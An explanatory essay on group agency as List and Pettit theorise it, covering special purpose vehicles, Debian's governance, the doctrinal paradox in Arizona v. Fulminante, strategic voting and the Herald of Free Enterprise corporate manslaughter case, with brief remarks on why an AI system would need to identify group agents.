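# Group agency as a test of which collectives count as agents

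## What makes a group an agent, and why the test matters for AI

Group agency is the capacity of some collectives to hold goals and judgments of their own and to act on them, much as a single person does. The usual candidates are firms, courts, churches and states, but not the pedestrians on a street at a given moment. Philosophers often care where the line falls because it bears on blame and legal rights, but it now also matters for AI safety. Some safety proposals would have AI systems respect the boundaries of other agents, which includes leaving their decisions and property alone. An AI system with that instruction has to know which collectives have decisions or property of their own. It could override a decision by a company's board, but rush-hour traffic makes no decisions to override, even though it also involves thousands of people and has large effects.

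The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed an influential test in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. Under this test, whether a group is an agent depends on how it works, not on its legal form. In *Group agency and social ontology*, a short summary of this work, List claims that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to groups, but that group agency still has individualistic foundations. On this theory, what a group does depends entirely on what its members do within its structure, without any separate group spirit.

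In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that talk of group goals need not be shorthand, so "Microsoft intends to raise its profits" need not just mean that its managers do. Economists model firms as rational actors, and political scientists modeled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. If the best explanation of something's behavior requires a certain property, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, which is roughly why we believe in gravity. The argument covers only collectives whose behavior we cannot explain otherwise, and a skeptic may doubt that there are many, but it does make the dispute partly empirical.

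### Goals, representations and a tidying robot

List and Pettit define an agent as a system that represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and can act on those representations to pursue those goals. The definition does not require consciousness or specify what the system is made of. List names three kinds of "hardware" for agency: biological in animals, electronic in robots, and social in groups.

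Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the definition with a simple robot whose one goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. Its sensors scan the tabletop. When a bottle falls over, the robot registers the bottle's position and size, rolls over to it, grips it and stands it up. If a cup falls on the far side of the table, the robot adjusts its movements to suit. Bad lighting may mislead it about where the bottle is, a failure of representation, or it may knock a glass off the edge while trying to lift it, a failure of action. The robot still counts as an agent despite such mistakes, since Pettit asks only for reliability under normal conditions.

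Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which turns to follow the sun. The sunflower also produces a regular result, but it adjusts to only one kind of variation, the angle of the light, and Pettit thinks it implausible to call that agency. The robot keeps the same goal but changes its means to suit the circumstances, and Pettit calls this purposive flexibility.

A company has the same parts. A sales forecast that the board has adopted can serve as a representation, a profit target can serve as a goal, and the action is what the staff do based on both.

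### Why outward behavior is not enough

Suppose the robot tidies the table perfectly, but a person in the next room is steering it by radio. Its behavior is the same, but the goals and representations behind it belong to that person. In *Two theories of group agency*, Strohmaier (2019) recounts a more elaborate version by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A human body has no brain, only a radio receiver connected to its nerves, and a computer on Mars works out every movement. Peacocke's point is that this body is a puppet, even though observers could predict it as well as they predict any neighbor by supposing that it wants and believes things.

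A lookup table raises a related doubt. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply to every possible turn in a conversation and retrieves the right one. A tidying robot could work the same way, with a stored movement for each arrangement of objects on a table. The lookup table would be enormous. Twenty objects, each either upright or on its side, already give 2<sup>20</sup> arrangements, a little over a million, before counting positions and shapes. But size is only a practical obstacle. If the lookup table were complete, an observer could not tell this robot from Pettit's by watching it, although nothing inside it forms a picture of the scene and works out what to do.

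A group can seem to have an intention that it lacks. Strohmaier points out that one can roughly predict humanity's behavior by ascribing to it an intention to raise the global temperature. Humanity has no such intention. The prediction works because billions of separate decisions add up to warming, and it fails whenever some countries close their coal plants, which a single agent that intended warming would not do.

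### Robustness inside and out

To exclude accidental patterns of this sort, List and Pettit require robustness, meaning that a group's agent-like behavior must persist when circumstances change and when its members' private attitudes change.

Suppose that the farmers in a village all want a drainage ditch clear, and they clear it together every spring. A visitor could predict the state of the ditch by supposing that the village wants it clear. Then half of the farmers switch to a crop that grows well in wet ground. Each farmer still wants something, but there is no longer an answer to what the village wants. List holds that when villagers cooperate on a public good, the agents are still the individuals. The requirement of internal robustness, which concerns variation inside the group, gives a reason for this view, because the village's apparent goal was an overlap of private goals and disappeared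 when they diverged.

A village council with a settled way of making decisions could have come out of the same change with a policy, perhaps one that many of the farmers disliked. List therefore does not treat quarrels among members as evidence against group agency. A party or a firm can contain lasting power struggles and still act as one body. However, a voting rule alone does not guarantee a coherent policy, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when each voter is consistent.

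The requirement that an agent can respond to varied situations rules out a different set of cases. Suppose workers with no union or committee walk out over a pay cut. They all agree about the cut, but then their employer offers company shares in place of the lost wages. Each worker may have an opinion about the shares, but there is no fact about what the strikers would reply as a group, because they have no way to decide on a reply. Pettit says such groups lack "a plan for making plans". A trade union has one, and Pettit counts unions as group agents, along with churches, parties and clubs.

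Robustness comes in degrees, and the theory sets no exact threshold. Pettit requires stability across what "intuitively" counts as a significant variety of situations, and only within the range that the group's organization equips it to handle. A chess club can still be an agent even if it has no idea how to respond to a flood. Some cases will remain borderline, and an AI system applying the test would have to treat its answers about them as uncertain.

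The requirement does not exclude puppets and complete lookup tables either. A puppet is as adaptable as whoever pulls the strings. To exclude it, one has to ask where the goals and representations are, which means looking at how the behavior comes about.

### Legal form and actual decisions

A functional criterion judges whether a collective is an agent by how it forms decisions and acts on them. A formal criterion uses the status someone has given the collective, for instance by entering it in a company register. The formal criterion is attractive for an AI system because registers are public and quick to search. The two criteria often agree, but a collective can meet either one without meeting the other.

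A bank that wants to raise money on its credit card loans can set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that takes over the loans and issues debt to investors. The vehicle may be a trust, a partnership or a corporation. *Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization* (Gorton and Souleles, 2007) describes these vehicles as having no employees and no premises. A trustee receives and pays out cash under rules fixed in the founding documents, and nobody makes any further decisions. The American accounting rules of the time encouraged this passivity by reserving the most favorable treatment for vehicles whose documents specified all of their activities and which could sell assets only as an automatic response to listed events. Gorton and Souleles call these vehicles "robot firms", but by Pettit's standard they are closer to the lookup table than to the tidying robot, which adapts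 its conduct to the scene in front of it.

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had created more than 3,000 special purpose vehicles. A formal criterion would count each one as a separate entity. Investors, however, seem not to have treated such vehicles as independent of their sponsors. Gorton and Souleles found that investors demanded higher yields on credit card debt when the sponsoring firm was riskier, even after allowing for the quality of the underlying loans. On paper, the sponsor's finances should hardly have mattered, but sponsors sometimes rescued their vehicles without any legal duty to do so, and only the sponsor could decide on a rescue.

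The opposite case is Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. In *Re: Planned obsolescence?*, a reply on one of the project's mailing lists, Kern (2025) defended a colleague's statement that Debian has no corporate entity. Kern explained that several nonprofits hold assets for Debian, but only where someone needed a legal entity. The best known of them, SPI, holds the trademark.

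Debian nevertheless makes many decisions. Under the constitution it ratified in March 2022 (Debian, 2022), the developers elect a leader every year and can overrule the leader by a vote. A technical committee of up to eight developers settles disputes about the software. The developers need a two-to-one majority to overrule the committee and a three-to-one majority to change the constitution. The constitution provides for both kinds of robustness. If there is no leader, the committee's chair and the project's secretary can act together in the leader's place, so the project can still make decisions. The leader may also make any decision that nobody else is responsible for, which allows Debian to deal with situations its founders did not foresee.

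The project's weak point is acting on its decisions. Its constitution obliges nobody to do any work and requires only that members not work against properly made decisions, so a decision could stand with no one willing to carry it out. But the volunteers have kept producing an operating system for decades, which suggests that this happens too rarely to cripple the project.

These two cases complicate the instruction to respect agents' decisions and property, because a special purpose vehicle owns assets but makes no decisions, while Debian makes decisions but in most countries cannot own anything directly. An AI agent trying to change a piece of Debian's software would need to know who maintains it and who can overrule the maintainer, which it could not learn from a company register. If it were handling Debian's money, it would also have to deal with a legal owner such as SPI, which has no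 authority over Debian's technical choices but does not have to carry out requests from Debian that exceed SPI's own legal powers. How a group functions is the better guide to who makes its decisions, though legal form still matters for ownership.

### Agency, responsibility and protection

Whether a group is an agent, whether others can fairly hold it responsible, and whether it deserves protection are separate questions. They are easy to confuse, partly because the word "person" can suggest all three at once.

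Responsibility requires more than agency. On List's account, the agent must also be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs to do so, and control its choice. A dog pursues goals and so meets the definition of an agent, but nobody holds it morally responsible for the damage it does. Many companies can weigh moral reasons through ethics committees and compliance departments, and Pettit calls groups that outsiders can engage in this way "conversable". A company with no such channel could be an agent without meeting the conditions for responsibility. List also warns against inferring responsibility from harm, since a hurricane is not responsible for the damage it does even when no human being is to blame.

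Neither agency nor the ability to tell right from wrong entitles a group to protection. A crime syndicate with a clear chain of command is an agent, and its members may well be able to tell right from wrong, but no one has a duty to respect its plans. The special purpose vehicle is not an agent, yet the law protects its assets for the sake of the people who lent money against them. List defends limited rights for companies on similarly practical grounds, since they could not do their work without owning property, making contracts and going to court. A stronger moral status, which would give us reason to care about a group or a machine for its own sake, is a separate matter that List connects with consciousness. For an AI system, then, learning that a group is an agent establishes that there is someone to ask, but leaves open how much weight the answer should carry.

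### Two readings of the test

Philosophers who accept a functional criterion disagree about what it takes for a group to have beliefs and goals. According to interpretivism, which Deborah Tollefsen defends, a group is an agent if treating it as one best explains and predicts its behavior. Functionalists such as Bryce Huebner also require the group to have internal states that play the right causal roles. To count as a belief about rain, for example, a state must respond to evidence of rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, lead to taking an umbrella. Strohmaier classes List and Pettit as interpretivists, although they also describe their view as functionalist. In his paper on AI, List instead treats successful interpretation as good evidence of agency but not as what constitutes it.

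Strohmaier argues for functionalism with a story about two university committees whose members, chosen by lot, happen to be exactly the same people. Each committee can dissolve itself or the other simply by forming the intention to do so. At a joint meeting, the members toss a coin to decide whether each committee will dissolve itself or the other, and both committees cease to exist. The two possible outcomes look identical from outside, but the members know which intention each committee formed. Functionalists can distinguish the outcomes by what happened at the meeting, but interpretivists have no difference in outward behavior to interpret.

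The example is contrived, and an interpretivist could reply that there is no fact about which committee dissolved which. Strohmaier finds that hard to believe when everyone in the room would give the same account. The objection depends more on what counts as outward behavior. Strohmaier treats discussion among the members as internal, but concedes that interpretivists never drew the line explicitly. They could avoid the objection by counting the minutes of a meeting as behavior, but then their view would differ little from functionalism.

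The choice between these readings makes little difference to an AI system dealing with a group from outside if the group publishes its procedures, as Debian does. The choice matters more with a secretive group, because conduct may be the only evidence available and a well-run puppet could pass for an agent.

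## How a court's votes can conflict with its verdict (Arizona v. Fulminante)

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority votes on a set of connected questions implied one verdict, but most justices favored the opposite one. Whether a man on death row would get a new trial therefore depended on how the Court counted the votes, by question or by outcome.

Police in Arizona suspected Oreste Fulminante of murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter, but at first nobody charged him. Later, while in a federal prison in New York for a firearms offense, he befriended Anthony Sarivola, an inmate who posed as an organized crime figure but was a paid FBI informant. Sarivola said he knew that other prisoners were treating Fulminante roughly because of a rumor that he had killed a child, and offered to protect him in exchange for the truth. Fulminante confessed. Sarivola's future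 wife, Donna, said that Fulminante also confessed to her on the day he left prison. An Arizona jury heard about both confessions and convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death.

The US Constitution bars prosecutors from using a coerced confession. But an appeals court can let a conviction stand despite many kinds of constitutional error if the error was "harmless", meaning the court is sure beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the result. So if Fulminante's confession to Sarivola was coerced, he was entitled to a new trial unless using a coerced confession can be a harmless error and was harmless in his case.

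### Nine justices and three questions

The justices joined one another's opinions part by part, so we can reconstruct each one's position on each question. The last column of the table gives the outcome that follows from each justice's own answers.

| Justice | Was the confession coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Was it harmless here? | Outcome on the justice's own views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
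| White | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Marshall | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Blackmun | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Stevens | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | Conviction stands |
| Rehnquist | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | Conviction stands |
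| **Majority** | **Yes, 5–4** | **Yes, 5–4** | **No, 5–3** | **Conviction stands, 5–4** |

On the first question, Justice White thought a credible threat of violence from other inmates was enough for coercion, though he called the question close. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied that Fulminante had agreed before trial that he never told Sarivola he was afraid or asked for protection. On the second, Rehnquist distinguished wrongly admitted evidence, which a court can weigh against the rest of the evidence, from defects such as a biased judge, which affect a trial from beginning to end. White objected that nobody can know how much weight a jury gave a confession. On the third, Rehnquist pointed to the confession to Donna Sarivola, which the jury was entitled to hear. White thought the two confessions had made each other more believable, and noted that the prosecutor had described the other evidence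 as "a little short" of proof.

Fulminante gets a new trial if the Court decides question by question, because majorities found that the confession was coerced and that its use was not harmless. But if each justice votes for the outcome that his or her own views support, the conviction stands by five votes to four. No justice agreed with the majority on all three questions. White and his three allies were outvoted on the second, Scalia on the third and Kennedy on the first, while Rehnquist and O'Connor were in the minority on two.

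Kennedy settled the conflict by accepting the majority's finding that the confession was coerced, although he did not think it was. He also thought its use had not been harmless, so he voted for a new trial, making the result five to four in Fulminante's favor. His stated reason was the need to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. Had he voted on his own view of coercion, the U.S. Supreme Court would have upheld the conviction even though majorities of its members had found that the confession was coerced and that its use was not harmless.

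White's group also deferred, though less noticeably. After losing on the second question, they applied the rule they had argued against and answered the third. They favored the same outcome either way, but if they had declined to answer the third question, only Kennedy would have found the error harmful, while three justices found it harmless.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already identified the general problem. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of adjudication ignored that appeals courts decide as groups. The conflict between the two ways of counting became known as the doctrinal paradox. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) argued that neither way is always better and that judges should choose between them openly, by a "metavote". The judges would first discuss matters such as whether the outcome or the reasoning is more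 important and how serious the consequences are.

A metavote would have let the whole Court make the choice of method in *Fulminante*, which instead depended on Kennedy. But it might not have produced a different kind of decision, because by the time the justices know one another's views, they also know which result each method gives. The five whose own views supported the conviction could have chosen the method that upheld it.

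### The same conflict with three members

A simpler example makes the source of the conflict easier to see. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses a case from Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant broke it (*q*), so liability amounts to *p* ∧ *q* (*p* and *q*).

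| Member | *p* | *q* | *p* ∧ *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A and B accept that there was a contract, and A and C accept that the defendant broke it. Only A accepts both premises, so B and C reject the conclusion.

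List and Pettit call the problem a discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that reasons about connected questions, with or without legal doctrine. The questions need not arise at the same time. In one of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a different majority decides each question, the party's budget decisions can be inconsistent even though each member's own views are consistent.

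### How often the dilemma arises

Suppose each member is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent views on the contract case: both claims are true, only *p* is, only *q* is, or neither is. Three members can then combine their views in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely ways. The dilemma arises only if one member accepts both claims, another accepts only *p* and the third only *q*. The members can divide those views among themselves in six ways, so the probability of the dilemma is 6/64, or about 9 percent.

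Under this assumption, a member's views on *p* and *q* are like two separate coin tosses, so a group with an odd number of members has a majority for each claim exactly a quarter of the time. The dilemma arises in all of those cases except the ones in which a majority also accepts *p* ∧ *q*. With three members, 16 of the 64 combinations give a majority for each claim, and 10 of those also give a majority for *p* ∧ *q*, which leaves the same 6. The probability of a dilemma is about 15 percent for five members and 20 percent for nine. It approaches one quarter as the group grows, because only about a quarter of the members in a large group will accept both claims, which makes a majority for *p* ∧ *q* very unlikely.

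Real judges seldom divide so evenly. In *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, List calculates the probability of a dilemma under a range of assumptions about how likely each view is. He proves that as the group grows, this probability approaches certainty under some conditions and zero under others. For example, if each member has a 60 percent chance of accepting *p* and, independently, a 60 percent chance of accepting *q*, a large group will almost certainly have majorities for both. But only about 36 percent of its members will accept both, so a dilemma is almost certain too. If the two chances are 80 percent, about 64 percent of members will accept both, and a dilemma almost certainly won't occur. The threshold is about 71 percent, the square root of one half. The equal-likelihood case falls between List's two kinds of result because each member has exactly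 a 50 percent chance of accepting each premise.

List connects the analysis with Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Suppose that *p* and *q* are both true and that each member judges each claim correctly 60 percent of the time. A large group would then almost certainly reach the correct conclusion if it voted on the premises, but almost certainly reach the wrong one if it voted directly on the conclusion. This is a reason to vote on premises if members judge independently, though judges who have read the same briefs and argued with one another probably do not.

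*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2001) also suggests that the doctrinal paradox is more likely than Condorcet's better-known paradox, in which majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. These figures suggest that the doctrinal paradox is not a freak result, though they don't measure how often actual courts or boards run into it.

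### Why other voting rules fail too

List and Pettit proved that a group cannot avoid the dilemma by replacing simple majority voting with another rule of this general kind, such as a two-thirds rule.

Their theorem applies to any group of at least two members whose agenda contains two basic propositions, *p* and *q*, together with *p* ∧ *q* and its negation. It assumes that every member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete means that the member accepts at least one of each proposition and its negation, and consistent means that the member never accepts both. Deductively closed means that the member accepts everything on the agenda that follows from what he or she already accepts. Under the theorem, no aggregation procedure can always give the group judgments with these same three properties and also meet the following three conditions:

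- **Universal domain:** the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments among themselves, so nobody's judgments have special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

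The three judges' votes show why the conditions conflict. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two (B and C) accept the negation of *p* ∧ *q*, so the court must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, the first two entail *p* ∧ *q*, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept *p* ∧ *q*, because it has not accepted the negation. But *p* ∧ *q* entails *p*, which the court has not accepted.

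The argument extends to any larger odd number of members. Each extra pair has one member who accepts both *p* and *q* and one who accepts neither, so it adds exactly one supporter to each of the three propositions. If the number is even, half the members can accept *p* ∧ *q* and the other half can accept its negation. The proposition and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

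Universal domain and anonymity are hard to object to, at least in a body of equals. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is more controversial. It forbids a group to treat some propositions as reasons for others, which courts do all the time. The theorem therefore allows for coherent groups, but a group can be coherent in every case only by giving up at least one of these conditions.

### Ways out and what they cost

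The available procedures give very different results for the three judges.

| Procedure | What the three judges decide together | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based voting | Accept *p*, *q* and *p* ∧ *q* | Systematicity: the majority against *p* ∧ *q* has no effect |
| Conclusion-based voting | Reject *p* ∧ *q*, with *p* and *q* left open | Systematicity and completeness |
| Sequential priority | Depends on the order of the votes | Systematicity: later votes may not count |
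| Straw vote and reconsideration | Whichever consistent set the members settle on | Systematicity, and any fixed link from first votes to result |
| One member decides | That member's views | Anonymity |
| Majority of more than two-thirds | Nothing | Completeness |

The court in *Fulminante* ended up following premise-based voting, which has the advantage that the group can give reasons for its conclusions. However, the members must first agree on what counts as a premise, and List and Pettit point out that the propositions themselves don't determine this. Legal doctrine settles the question for judges, but a committee choosing a new colleague may include one person who reasons from the candidate's merits to a decision and another who is so sure of the decision that he revises his view of the merits.

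Under sequential priority, a group takes propositions one at a time and treats earlier decisions as binding. If the three judges vote on *p* and then on *q*, they accept both and are committed to liability. If they vote on *p* and then on liability, they accept that there was a contract but reject liability, so they must conclude that there was no breach. If they vote on *q* and then on liability, they must conclude that there was no contract. The judges' opinions are the same each time, but whoever sets the order of the votes can choose among three sets of findings. A group that keeps to its past decisions works in roughly this way, with the order set by when each issue came up. The party with the budget problem could stay consistent by letting its votes on taxes and defense determine its policy on other spending, but it might be stuck with a mistake made in January.

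Pettit favors a more flexible method, in which the members take a straw vote, check whether the results are consistent, and, if they are not, discuss which judgment to give up before voting again. The three judges might reexamine the evidence of breach and find it weaker than they had thought, or they might accept that their findings make the defendant liable. Unlike premise-based voting, this method lets the group correct a bad premise. But it is less predictable, because the same first votes can lead to different results, and it depends on the members' willingness to compromise. Kennedy's vote resembles a one-person version of this method, since he knew the other justices' positions, saw that the results would conflict, and accepted the majority's view on the question he had lost.

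The other options suit fewer groups. Letting one member decide ensures consistency if that member is consistent, but it wastes what the others know. Requiring more than two-thirds support also prevents contradictions when there are three propositions to decide, counting each proposition and its negation as one. In a group of three, that means unanimity. The three judges are not unanimous on any of the propositions, so this rule would leave the court without the verdict it has to give.

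A group can also hope that its members' views will converge. List and Pettit cite a result by List that majority voting produces consistent views if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on each proposition, all those in favor are on one side of all those against. The majority then shares the views of the person in the middle. The three judges cannot form such a line. C is alone in rejecting *p*, B in rejecting *q* and A in accepting *p* ∧ *q*, so each of the three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. Discussion may bring members closer to such a pattern, but it is not guaranteed to.

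### What a group's judgments depend on

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgments depend on its members' attitudes taken as a whole, but not proposition by proposition. For instance, in another example from their 2002 paper, three workers own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and they can all bear the loss of pay. Two workers accept each premise, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. If the company decides by premise-based voting, it gives up the pay rise anyway.

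Now suppose that all three workers had thought the danger trivial. Each would again have opposed the sacrifice, but the company would have rejected it. The workers' votes on the sacrifice are the same in both cases while the company's decision differs, so the company's view can't be worked out from those votes alone. It can be worked out exactly from all the workers' judgments and the company's procedure. Group judgments can therefore be more than summaries of individual ones and still have the individualistic foundations that List claims for them.

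Pettit uses this point against an older theory of groups. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a multitude becomes one person when its members authorize a representative to speak and act for them. The multitude is one only because its representative is one. When a king speaks for a people, the opinions are his own, and attributing them to the people is a useful fiction. Hobbes thought an assembly could also serve as the representative if everyone treated the voice of its majority as the voice of all.

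The discursive dilemma shows that an assembly cannot easily replace a king. A sane king can be expected to notice when he contradicts himself, but in an assembly different people may form the majority on each question, and no one has to reconcile the majorities' answers. Pettit accepts that groups need an authorized voice, and he later made spokespersons central to his account. But he argues that when no individual dictates that voice, the members have to construct it, and it may then express judgments that no member and no majority holds. On his view, such a group has a mind of its own in a sense that Hobbes's theory cannot explain.

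This is a good argument against taking the majority's voice as the group's, but a weaker argument that group agents are real. A Hobbesian could say that members may authorize a procedure, such as premise-based voting, just as they may authorize a king, and that the result is no less a fiction. A pocket calculator could apply the premise-based rule to three judges' votes and produce consistent findings that two of them reject, but this would not make the judges and the calculator an agent. Pettit also needs to show that the group meets the rest of the functional criterion, which includes having goals and acting reliably on its judgments. Hobbes's theory also still seems right about some groups, such as a company whose opinions are those of a founder who decides everything.

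### Moen's objection from strategic voting

The argument so far has assumed that members report their judgments honestly, but the philosopher Lars Moen doubts that they will. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), he argues that analysis at the level of individuals undermines realism about group agents, and much of his case rests on strategic voting. If members misreport their views to get the result they want, the group's judgments follow from those wants, and the procedure that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own does little to explain them.

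Under premise-based voting, the three judges' honest votes make the defendant liable. Suppose that B cares only about the verdict and thinks the defendant should win. B believes that there was a contract but votes that there was none. Only A now supports *p*, so the claim fails. B does not need to know how the others will vote, because a vote against either premise can never make liability more likely. C can do the same with *q*. If both do, the court finds that there was neither a contract nor a breach, which none of the judges believes, and it reaches the verdict that a direct vote on liability would have given.

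Moen also makes the stronger claim that when members vote strategically, the procedure makes no difference to the outcome. This is right about the verdict if B and C care only about the verdict, but it is less secure if they care about the premises. Moen expects that under conclusion-based voting they would then vote for liability against their own beliefs, so that the court would accept both premises, as it would under premise-based voting. But B accepts only *p* and C accepts only *q*. If the court rejects both premises whenever it rejects liability, it will agree with B on one premise and with C on the other, whichever way the vote on liability goes. Assuming B and C care equally about the two premises, neither has a reason to vote against their beliefs, and the two procedures lead to opposite findings.

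In earlier work, Moen argued that strategic voting can also lead a group to form false beliefs, which makes it harder to predict by treating it as a rational agent. A party might have three members who all know that greenhouse gas emissions cause warming, two of whom oppose cutting emissions for other reasons. To be sure of blocking the policy, those two vote against every premise that supports it, and the party officially denies something that all its members believe. An observer who treated the party as a rational agent would look for evidence that misled it and find none, because the denial comes from how the two members voted. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory*, another of Moen's papers, extends the argument to agenda control. In the example of the judges, each of the three orders led to different findings, so a chair who chose the order would have chosen the findings.

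In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit suggest two remedies for strategic voting. A group can match its procedure to what its members care about, since people who care about the premises have no reason to lie under premise-based voting. It can also encourage a culture in which members approve of honesty and disapprove of tactical voting. Moen answers that the first remedy still lets the members' preferences determine the outcome, and that the second works only if members know one another's real opinions and disapprove of those who misreport them, which is unlikely when most of them like the result.

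*Fulminante* offers some evidence that judges do not always vote strategically. Scalia thought the conviction should stand, and he could have secured that outcome by joining Rehnquist to form a majority for no coercion. Instead, he joined White in finding coercion. Kennedy could also have upheld the conviction by voting on his own view of coercion, but he voted for a new trial that his own answers did not support. Moen could reply that Scalia may have cared more about the law on confessions than about one prisoner, and that Kennedy preferred a clear ruling. But if every motive for honesty counts as one more preference, the claim that preferences determine the outcome no longer implies that members will vote strategically.

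List and Pettit already accept that members' attitudes, together with the group's procedure, determine what the group thinks, and it is no surprise that those attitudes include preferences. B's lie about the contract makes sense only because the court votes on premises. If the objection is right, strategic voting threatens a different claim, that the group's judgments are independent enough of its members' wishes to need an explanation of their own. The threat is probably greatest in a committee that votes by secret ballot and whose members care only about the result. It is smaller in a court where judges have to sign their reasons, because a judge who lies about a premise must defend the lie in print and may have to follow it as precedent in later cases.

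## A company after a fatal accident (the Herald of Free Enterprise)

The justices in *Fulminante* signed their opinions, so anyone can trace the Court's decision to the people who made it. Companies rarely keep such complete records, and after a fatal accident it can be hard to find any one person whose decision led to it.

On March 6, 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water rushed onto the vehicle deck, and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the number of deaths as 193, five more than the official inquiry confirmed in its report.

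The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, was supposed to close the doors but was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, Leslie Sabel, was responsible for making sure they were closed, but he left the vehicle deck while they were still open. The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light. He assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise.

### What the inquiry found

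Justice Barry Sheen, who led the inquiry, held all three men partly responsible but also blamed their employer, Townsend Thoresen. In *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*, the Los Angeles Times quotes his conclusion that "the disease of sloppiness" affected the management from top to bottom. In *Personnel Today*, Francis Kean quotes another finding, that the directors had never considered what instructions would keep the company's ships safe.

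Sheen's report supports this with evidence that the company's ferries had put to sea with their doors open at least five times before. In 1983 a sister ship did so, also because an assistant bosun had fallen asleep. Managers knew about some of these sailings but did not warn the other captains. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers on shore refused, one of them joking about whether the crewman was awake and sober. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted the lights to other ships in its fleet.

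The company's standing orders were also part of the problem. Under them, the heads of each department had to report anything that would keep the ship from being ready on time, and the captain was to assume that the ship was ready for sea if he heard nothing. In List and Pettit's terms, this order gave the company a way of forming a belief about each ship, but if nobody reported a problem, the company would believe the ship was ready whether or not it was. A single faulty representation does not stop a system from being an agent, though, and the company could still run ferries to a timetable.

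### The search for a directing mind

In the fall of 1987, a coroner's jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing for 187 of the victims (Spooner 1995). Prosecutors later charged eight defendants with manslaughter: seven people, from Stanley up to directors, and the company itself, by then renamed P&O European Ferries (Dover). The company argued that only a human being can commit manslaughter, but the court accepted that a corporation could be convicted of it (Douglas, *Master or Servant*).

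The trial nevertheless collapsed after 27 days, according to The Independent's *When Tragedy Strikes, Who Is to Blame?* The judge told the jury there was not enough evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including Lewry. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the first officer and the assistant bosun, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

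The company was acquitted because of a rule in English law called the identification doctrine. Under it, a company was guilty of a crime such as manslaughter only if someone who counted as its "directing mind" was guilty of the same crime. The phrase goes back to a 1915 case about another ship, in which Viscount Haldane reasoned that a corporation has no mind of its own, so a court must look for the person who directs it. In 1971, the House of Lords applied the doctrine to a Tesco supermarket that had charged more for washing powder than the price on its poster. It held that the store's manager, one of hundreds, was too junior to be Tesco's directing mind, so his carelessness did not count as Tesco's.

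Lewry and his crew were too junior as well, and the evidence did not show that any director was guilty. The prosecution also could not combine what different people knew. Suppose one manager knows that the captains have no door lights, a second knows that ships have sailed with open doors, and a third knows how quickly water on a vehicle deck can capsize a ferry. Together they know enough to see the danger, but the rule required one senior person who was guilty on his own.

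This is close to Hobbes's theory of groups, with a director in place of the king. The rule also favors large organizations, where directors are further from the work. An English jury first convicted a company of manslaughter in 1994, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The firm that ran the activity center was so small that its managing director was plainly its directing mind, and the jury convicted them both. Kean, writing before Parliament changed the law, counted only six prosecutions of this kind.

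After seven people died in a rail crash at Southall in 1997, the train company also escaped a manslaughter conviction, and the government's chief lawyer asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law. In *Attorney General's Reference No 2/1999* (2000), the judges upheld the rule, deciding that a "non-human defendant" could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless an identified human being was also guilty.

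### French's decision structure

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French had already proposed a way to identify a company's decisions without looking for a directing mind. He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. The first is an organization chart, which sets out the company's positions and who answers to whom. The second is a set of rules for recognizing a decision as the company's. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement that two officers approve any large purchase. Others come from the company's basic policies.

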